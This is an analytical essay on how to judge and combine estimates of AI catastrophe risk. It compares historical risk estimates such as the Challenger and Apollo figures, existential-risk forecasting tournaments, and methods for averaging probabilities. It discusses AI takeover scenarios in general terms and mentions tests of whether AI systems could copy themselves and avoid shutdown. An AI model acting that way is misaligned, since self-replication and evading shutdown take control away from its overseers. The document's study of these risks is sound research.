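The recalculation relies on hindsight. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, because nobody yet understood the faults that caused the two accidents. That implies an estimate of about 1 in 50, so the engineers' figure was within a factor of two of what a full analysis could have produced at the time.

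The flight record before the accident could hardly have shown whether the managers or the engineers were right. The first 24 flights all returned safely. That was almost certain under the managers' figure, but it also had a 79% chance under the engineers' figure, so the record favoured the managers by a factor of only 1.3. If the true risk was around 1 in 10, NASA had been lucky, since the chance of 24 safe flights was only about 8%. Feynman compared confidence based on past safe flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

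Managers had reasons to want a low risk estimate. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the Shuttle was unpopular and that NASA exaggerated its promised performance to keep political support. But the managers may have believed what they said. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones discusses, found that they had followed NASA's rules and sincerely accepted the risk. Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and staff gradually came to regard the damage as normal.

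An earlier false alarm may have contributed to this confidence. During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's head feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the analyses. Astronauts then landed on the Moon six times, and none died in flight. Jones attributes this success to the intense effort that fear of failure produced. If that is right, Apollo was another case of prevented harm, but NASA learned to distrust pessimistic calculations and designed the Shuttle without them.

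Engineers also disagreed with each other, so the contrast between engineers and managers was less clear than people often suggest. For the main engines alone, NASA's engineers estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000. Both groups worked closely with the hardware, so MacKenzie's certainty trough can't easily explain the difference. The engines never caused the loss of a Shuttle. The chance of that was 64% under the NASA engineers' estimate and 99% under Rocketdyne's, so the record slightly favours the manufacturer's estimate.

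Other risk estimates have been too low because they left out hazards that nobody had recognised. Benjamin and colleagues note that a famous US study predicted one meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, while three occurred in about 15,000 years worldwide, four times the predicted rate. The total initial risk was about 10 times the known risk for early Soviet rockets and about 3 times for early American ones. The Delta rocket, which used parts and lessons from a predecessor, had almost no hidden risk. Advanced AI is probably closer to the early rockets, which were newer designs, than to Delta. However, these multipliers correct engineering analyses of known faults, and nobody has such an analysis for AI catastrophe.

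### What these cases can say about AI

Mazur's valid warnings concerned all kinds of health threats, most of them far smaller than extinction, so his 58% should not be taken as the chance that a warning about AI is valid. A warning that AI will cause serious harm could be valid even if a warning that it will kill everyone is false. Warnings about AI share some features with Mazur's true cases and some with his false ones. Many come from scientists at leading institutions, but often as personal judgements rather than research findings, and at a time when AI is already in the news for other dangers.

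Collections of disasters can't show how often reassurances fail. Suppose companies vouch for 1,000 products and 20 turn out to be harmful. A book about those 20 would make the companies look wrong every time, although they were right about 98% of their products. But because they vouched for all 1,000, their assurances didn't help anyone tell the harmful ones from the safe ones. To judge AI companies' reassurances this way, researchers would need a list of claims compiled before the outcomes were known.

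The evidence behind the warnings differs too. Henderson could point to dead refinery workers, and the Shuttle engineers could count failed rockets, but no AI takeover has yet happened. Like the damaged booster seals, failures in tests of AI systems may be signs of a design that does not work as intended, but researchers don't know how often such failures would lead to a loss of control. In this respect, the case for AI catastrophe is closer to the fears about recombinant DNA or Ehrlich's famines, where people also reasoned about something that had not yet happened. Those two fears were exaggerated, but two cases are too few to show that such reasoning usually fails.

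A historical count of false alarms can't include a correct warning of extinction, because no historian would survive to record it. Imagine 100 civilisations that each develop ten technologies, each with a 5% chance of killing everyone. About 60 would survive all ten. Their historians would find that all ten extinction warnings had been false alarms, exactly as they would if the technologies had been harmless. A historian who reasons that their civilisation might not have survived can count its survival as evidence of safety, but that evidence favours harmless technologies over dangerous ones by a factor of only about 1.7 (100 survivors against 60). Some philosophers would give survival even less weight, because nobody could have observed their own civilisation's extinction.

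Disasters short of extinction leave witnesses, so the fact that no technological accident has killed a tenth of humanity is somewhat better evidence than the fact that humanity has survived. But that record mainly covers technologies that people could switch off or stop using.

Even when most alarms are false, the expected loss (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) can also be large. The swine flu programme's initial budget was $135 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the US $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of that cost, the programme was worth its budget at any probability of a similar pandemic above about 7%, leaving aside lives saved and side effects. Officials could have raised 13 false alarms for every real one and still broken even. A 5% chance of extinction, with 8 billion people alive, means an expected loss of 400 million lives.

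This arithmetic can justify precautions, but it can't show that the 5% is correct. Anyone could make an invented danger look urgent by claiming it threatens everybody.

The older cases are more useful for judging how a person's position affects their estimate. People often leaned towards the mistake that would hurt them less. NASA's managers gave a very low estimate of the Shuttle's risk when a frank one threatened its funding. Health officials in 1976 and managers facing the year 2000 bug would have been blamed for missing a danger, and they prepared for the worst. Berg and his colleagues don't fit the pattern, because their alarm slowed their own research. The pattern also comes from a handful of famous cases, so it is reasonable to suspect a similar bias in other estimates but not to assume it.

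Concern for reputation may restrain people on both sides of the debate about AI extinction less than it did in the older cases. A manager who ignored the year 2000 bug could expect the board's anger in January if systems failed. But nobody will be left to blame an AI executive who wrongly dismisses extinction, and a false alarm about 2100 will do little damage to anyone's reputation today.

The cases give no reason to assume that AI estimates err in a particular direction. The estimates from NASA's managers were too low by a factor of about 10,000 and those from its engineers by about 10, while Ehrlich's were too high by perhaps 100. The eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters is small by comparison, and either group could be wrong by more than that. The Shuttle case is a reason to listen to staff who work directly on a system when they describe faults they have measured. But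 the Shuttle engineers knew how often rockets with similar faults had exploded, and AI company staff have no equivalent figure for how often the faults they find would lead to catastrophe.

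## What forecasting records show about optimists and pessimists

Several projects have asked the same people about human extinction and about events only a few years away. Many of the short-term questions now have answers, so researchers can check whether people who fear an AI catastrophe forecast better or worse than people who don't.

### Fame, ideology and accuracy

From the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average these experts did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Simple rules that projected recent trends forward did better than the experts.

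Left-wing and right-wing experts were about equally accurate. So were "boomsters", who expected growth and ingenuity to overcome most problems, and "doomsters", who expected scarcity and collapse. Accuracy depended more on how experts reasoned. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions. The worst forecasts came from big-idea experts with extreme views who made long-range predictions about their own specialities.

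Tetlock found that experts who often appeared in the media were more overconfident than obscure ones. Journalists like guests with a simple story and few doubts, and such people tend to forecast badly anyway, so fame may not have caused the overconfidence. In the AI debate, someone who is sure of doom or sure of safety makes a better guest than someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Tetlock's results are a reason not to give either confident view extra weight because the person holding it is well known, but they don't show which view is further from the truth.

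Tetlock later helped lead a team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The team called the top 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters." Most of the questions concerned events within about a year.

### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock and other researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and could revise them until the end.

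The organisers offered money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They could not wait until 2100 to pay for forecasts about that year, and they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction. So for questions beyond 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for guessing what other participants will say. A participant who privately put the risk at 10% could still score well by guessing that most superforecasters would put it below 1%.

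The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. "Extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000, according to an account of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

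The optimists and pessimists stayed far apart. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion "neither side materially moved the other's views".

The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about risks other than AI. Nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074% and almost as large a ratio as the one for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An explanation that applies only to AI, such as the influence of a few admired writers on the subject, therefore can't account for the whole disagreement. Specialists may choose their subject because it worries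 them, or people may differ in how dangerous they think the world is. Effective altruism may also have raised estimates for several risks at once, since many of the experts had links to it.

### Why so few participants changed their minds

Some of the reasons were practical. Participants debated in written comments, often with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One participant waited so long for replies, more than a week, that he or she had forgotten the details when they came. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas, because spending months on a forecasting tournament was a much odder choice for them than for superforecasters.

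Participants had also arrived with very different views of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He found that many superforecasters thought recent progress was hype. He considered this understandable for people who followed AI through headlines, since they would have seen 75 years of exaggerated promises. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held this view, and he was not ready to argue against it. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met.

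Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a bad score. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive decades from now would give the same forecasts. The believers also overestimated how high other participants' long-range AI forecasts would be. This is better evidence of social influence, since people who mostly talk to others who share their fears are likely to think those fears are common.

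Hadshar and the institute call superforecasters "a relatively small social group" whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

The people with the best reciprocal scores gave especially low estimates. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (five people). If reciprocal scores are a sign of good judgement, these low numbers deserve extra weight. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone who shares the superforecasters' view can guess it accurately and score well without special insight. The same pattern would then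 appear even if that view were wrong.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive debate between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

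Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that would leave humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Those changes closed about 8% of the gap in log-odds, and many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments.

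The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group, so lack of effort on their part can't explain the result. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, although a commenter noticed that the sceptics had left out the worried group's main argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed on much about AI's long-term effects and disagreed mainly about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

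The two groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be very hard. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents, and feared that smarter machines could do the same to humans. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One commenter explained this difference without appealing to temperament, arguing that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because past events support the other side.

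Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Another informative question, for both groups, was whether their own peers would change their minds. Waiting for peers is sensible if they will study new evidence first. But if everyone waits for the others, a group can keep the wrong estimate for a long time.

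A different commenter thought the worried side would lose more by changing their estimates. In their view, someone who believes they are helping to prevent the end of the world would have to give up a sense of great purpose, while a superforecaster could go from 0.1% to 2% and lose little. That is plausible, although superforecasters may also take pride in resisting dramatic stories. The project's results can't show which pressure was stronger. The project also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so its results are weak evidence of how someone undecided would respond to the same arguments.

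### Scores on questions with known answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
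| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four outcomes favours the experts by a factor of between two and four, based on the ratio between the groups' probabilities. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, but only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how fast AI models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

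The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and green technology, so the AI experts' better record may partly come from a general tendency among experts to expect fast change in their own field.

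Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend.

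The institute also compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero for every risk. With so few questions, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship, but the results don't support the claim that good forecasters are especially worried or especially calm.

### Faster progress and earlier dates

Superforecasters have since raised their expectations for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the two groups (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their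 AI Timelines*, 2026).

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Assuming AI outperforms most top professionals at non-physical work this century, the superforecasters' median year for this is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

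The whole panel underestimated AI in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median expert said 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, that AI agents had found, as Live Science reported that month. Some panelists had answered low because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years, so part of the error came from the rules rather than from misjudging AI.

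People who expect very rapid progress have also been too cautious. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Several people whose views its author respected called them somewhat too bullish. By August, AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, though none had organised a wedding. The author did not think this automatically called for a higher probability of an intelligence explosion, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

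This record doesn't hold for every question about AI. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 were about right on benchmarks and underestimated revenue, but overestimated how much public attention AI would get, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has shortened his AI timelines. He once gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

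Patel changed his mind in about three months. He mentions debates with people who disagreed with him, and thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, for help with much of the research and writing. These people could have influenced him towards early dates. But he also cites AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, which anyone could observe. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. Mere loyalty to a group is a less likely explanation because he was conceding part of a position he was known for.

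Ege Erdil co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, but in April 2025 he expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible (Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is still 30 years away*). By November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) compares that 20% with the estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which is above 50%. Erdil might gain from persuading investors that automation is close, so his later date is hard to explain by financial interest.

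An unbiased forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A long run of revisions towards faster progress therefore suggests that earlier forecasts were biased towards slow progress. But Patel, Erdil and the panel were all reacting to the same advances in AI, so their revisions are not independent evidence of this bias.

### "They underestimated progress, so they underestimate danger"

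The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk need not be too low as well, unless they were counting on slow progress to keep people safe.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' odds were therefore nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. Different expectations about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 seem to explain only about a sixth of the two groups' disagreement, measured in log-odds.

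That calculation probably understates the effect of very fast progress, because AGI in 2069 would leave decades more to prepare than AGI in 2029. LEAP's experts think rapid progress by 2030 would make a global AI catastrophe this century five times as likely as slow progress would. McCluskey guessed that about half of the tournament's disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become.

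Being wrong about the speed of progress distorts a forecast for the next few years much more than one for the rest of the century. Suppose two people think that superintelligence would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe soon after it arrives. One gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 20%, but both give it 95% by 2100. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2030 are 8% and 2%, but by 2100 both are 9.5%.

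People who expect powerful AI soon don't always expect it to go badly. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts, even though the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed in their debate about how well future AIs would treat people and how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice, and Patel's new dates don't settle that disagreement.

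The superforecasters' errors about progress are therefore a good reason to raise their 2022 estimate from 0.38% towards 1%, and perhaps somewhat higher for people who expect AGI within a few years. Raising it to the experts' 3% or the safety leaders' 25% would also require evidence that superforecasters misjudge what powerful AI would do.

### "They forecast best, so trust their low number"

The opposite argument starts from the superforecasters' record in geopolitics, which they earned in open competition. But in the 2022 tournament they were no more accurate overall than the experts, and they were worse on AI. The Samotsvety forecasters also have excellent records, and their estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are much higher than the superforecasters'.

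Even a perfect record on short-range questions might not show that a forecaster can judge the risk of extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes too slowly and it isn't clear which short-range questions could stand in for extinction. Tetlock has promoted tournaments for years, which makes his doubts more credible than a rival's would be.

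Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed that the two groups gave similar answers on questions with plenty of past data, such as global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares emergencies. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war or an AI takeover. Good scores on questions with plenty of past data don't show whose judgement to trust about unprecedented events.

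Short-range questions can reward forecasters for underestimating rare risks. If ten rare disasters each have a 2% chance of happening within three years, there is an 82% chance that none will happen. In that case, a forecaster who called all ten impossible would get the best score. This is partly why the rule of predicting no change did well in the tournament, though that rule would always have put the risk of extinction at zero.

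Defenders of superforecasters can reply that some of the habits superforecasters share should help on any subject. Superforecasters check how often similar things have happened, distrust vivid stories and change their minds in small steps. These habits guard against errors that people make about wars and elections, and probably about AI too. They help less when people disagree about which past events are similar. Someone who compares AI with earlier inventions will start with a very low estimate of extinction risk, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species will start with a much higher one.

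Forecasts that look decades ahead have had mixed results. Tetlock and three colleagues checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with long-range forecasts, at least on subjects where similar events have happened before.

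Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. He felt obliged to take the tournament seriously and lowered his estimate to 20–25%, but no further, because the sceptics' arguments that McCluskey described seemed weak to him.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but it would be evidence about how fast AI advances, not about whether it kills everyone.

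## Weighting estimates from groups that may be biased

No group's forecasting record justifies trusting it completely on AI catastrophe, so anyone who wants a single number has to combine several groups' estimates. An estimate's weight is its share of influence on the combined number. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes weights as measuring how much the person combining the forecasts trusts each expert.

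A reader can correct an estimate by changing the number before combining it with others, give it less weight, or discard it by giving it no weight. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its owner can subtract two. If the readings jump around at random, the owner should rely on them less, and if the scale is stuck at 70 kilograms, the owner should ignore it. Similarly, a reader should correct estimates for bias and give noisy ones less weight. Weighting can't remove a bias that every group shares. For example, no weighted average of 25%, 5% and 1% can fall below 1%, even if all three estimates are too high.

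### Two kinds of average

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are. The main alternative converts each probability to log-odds, averages those and converts the result back to a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the two methods linear and logarithmic pooling. For estimates of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the log-odds average is 3.2%.

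Very low estimates affect the log-odds average much more than the arithmetic mean. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the log-odds average is about 1%. If the second expert says one in a trillion instead, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the log-odds average falls to about one in three million. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that this makes log-odds averaging dangerous, because one unreliable source can move the result without limit. A commenter replied that averaging log-odds had far outperformed the arithmetic mean in the cases they cared about. That is useful evidence for questions with known answers, but it can't show which method is better for estimating the risk of extinction.

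Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right way to combine estimates depends on what the numbers mean and how the sources are related. The arithmetic mean is correct if each estimate assumes a different account of the world and only one account is true. A reader who gives a 30% chance to an account that implies a 25% risk, and a 70% chance to one that implies a 1% risk, should estimate 8.2%. The log-odds average is correct if the sources are repeating the same evidence.

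If the sources have independent evidence, neither average is correct. Suppose two groups both say 5%. If they have the same evidence, the combined estimate should be 5%. But if both started at 1% and found independent evidence of danger, the combined estimate should be about 22%. If both started at 50% and found independent evidence of safety, it should be about 0.3%.

Some researchers recommend extremizing an average, which means pushing it closer to 0 or 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small push is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters have different information. Extremizing would lower an estimate of 5%, which would be a mistake for the two groups that started at 1%. It would also be a mistake for groups that mostly share their evidence, as AI forecasters probably do.

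### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a group of safety researchers puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, a group of AI researchers puts it at 5% and a group of generalist forecasters puts it at 1%. The arithmetic mean is 10.3%. In log-odds, the estimates are −1.10, −2.94 and −4.60. Their average is −2.88, which converts back to a probability of 5.3%.

A reader then decides that selection has raised the safety researchers' estimate by 1 in log-odds, and that enthusiasm for their field has lowered the AI researchers' estimate by 0.5. Correcting for this lowers the safety researchers' estimate from 25% to 10.9% and raises the AI researchers' estimate from 5% to 8.0%.

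| | Arithmetic mean | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| After corrections | 6.6% | 4.5% |

Switching from the arithmetic mean to the log-odds average lowers the original result by 5 percentage points, and the corrections then lower it by less than 1 point. Their effect is small because they partly cancel out, and the net change of −0.5 in log-odds is spread over three groups. The corrections lower the arithmetic mean more, though still by only 3.7 points, because the 25% estimate accounts for most of that mean.

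The corrections matter more relative to the choice of averaging method when the groups' estimates are closer together. With estimates of 10%, 5% and 3%, the arithmetic mean is 6.0% and the log-odds average is 5.4%. The same corrections lower the log-odds average to 4.6%, a slightly larger change than switching methods makes. Corrections also matter more when they all go in the same direction. Lowering all three original estimates by 1 in log-odds reduces their log-odds average from 5.3% to 2.0%. For the original estimates, the corrections matter as much as the choice of method when they lower the log-odds by about 0.72 on average, which roughly halves the odds.

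The averaging method matters even more when the groups are further apart. If the forecasters say 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 10.3% to 10.0%, but the log-odds average drops to 1.2%. Weights can have a larger effect than these corrections. With the original inputs, doubling the safety researchers' weight raises the log-odds average to 8.1%, and doubling the forecasters' weight lowers it to 3.5%.

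### Equal weights, records, corrections or arguments

The simplest policy is to give every group the same weight. Forecasters in many fields have found that carefully chosen weights often fail to beat a simple average, which is known as the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, most explanations point to errors in estimating the weights, which can more than cancel any gain from using them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be "surprisingly disparate" before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully. The case for equal weights seems even stronger here because there are no past extinctions from which to estimate better ones.

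But someone still has to decide what counts as a group. If a reader splits the safety researchers into two groups that both estimate 25%, the log-odds average rises from 5.3% to 8.1%, although nobody has changed their estimate. Giving each person the same weight creates a different problem, because the 1,321 AI authors would have 90% of the weight in a pool with the 59 safety leaders and the 88 superforecasters.

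Weighting groups by their forecasting record avoids favoring them for size or prestige. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such estimates, but they write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasting experts deserve more trust than AI experts, if anyone does. However, the groups barely differed in accuracy in the 2022 tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining many forecasts helped far more on those questions than picking the right group would have.

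A reader who knows the size of a group's bias can do better by correcting for it than by giving the group less weight. For example, if a source always reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence supports, halving them gives the log-odds that the evidence does support. But nobody has measured the biases in estimates of AI catastrophe, and a guessed correction can easily affect the result more than the original estimate does.

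Liam Robins's published estimates show how this can happen. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Robins tried to state every assumption behind an estimate of AI risk. The follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives the earlier result as 3.38%. It explains that Robins multiplied probabilities for a series of claims to get 37.5%, then lowered the result for three reasons: past predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and AI developers and officials did not seem alarmed. Together, these adjustments divided the odds by about 17.

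A year later, Robins called this a mistake and dropped two of the three adjustments. Robins's own estimate had risen to 42.2%, and the arithmetic mean of that and the superforecasters' 0.88%, with a 60% weight on theirs, was 17.4%. Most of the increase from 3.38% came from the change of method. Robins admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. The type of average also matters, since averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%. The arithmetic mean would have been 16.9% even if the superforecasters had said zero.

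The remaining option is to judge the arguments directly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. A reader may learn more by examining the case for that loop than by averaging the two sides' numbers. In November 2025, members of both camps jointly set out their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which makes those views easier to compare.

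A reader who ignores every group relies entirely on their own judgement, which their social surroundings may also bias. Experts may also notice things that they can't fully explain. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a remark from 1974 that "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information". It is probably sensible for most readers to judge the arguments they can follow, start with roughly equal weights for the rest, and correct only for biases they have specific evidence of.

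### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these combined numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: induction from similar past events, deduction from a reliable model, or subjective judgement. Insurers use induction when they rely on accident records for similar drivers. Astronomers combine induction and deduction for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and the physics of collisions to estimate the risk from large ones. AI extinction has neither similar past events nor a reliable model, which leaves only subjective judgement, described by Narayanan and Kapoor as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

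Some forecasters partly agree. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton put the risk at 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds, saying that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than usual. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find security flaws.

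The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and would cost 2% as much as the catastrophe itself. Someone who compares expected costs and rejects the precaution must think the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. In the worked example, all four combined estimates are above 2%, so a rough estimate is enough to justify the precaution, and the reader doesn't need to decide which average is right. If the precaution cost 8% as much as the catastrophe, the decision would depend on which average the reader chose, and a rough estimate wouldn't be enough.

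Real policies are harder to judge because their effects are uncertain. A restriction that lowers the risk from 5% to 4% may be worth having, but one that raises it to 6% is harmful even in the view of someone very worried about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting AI to a few companies could raise the risk by creating single points of failure. A commenter on their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

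Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help whether the risk is high or low. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* lists several, including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But it also supports promoting competition and open model releases, which it says might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government can't decide whether to accept that trade-off without some view of how likely such an AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, saying that subjective expert estimates remain important for setting priorities even though nobody can know the objective probability.

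The political objection to using these estimates is stronger than the claim that they are useless. A person can reasonably act on a rough guess in their own life, but a government that imposes burdens on others owes them better reasons. So does a government that exposes people to a serious risk by doing nothing.

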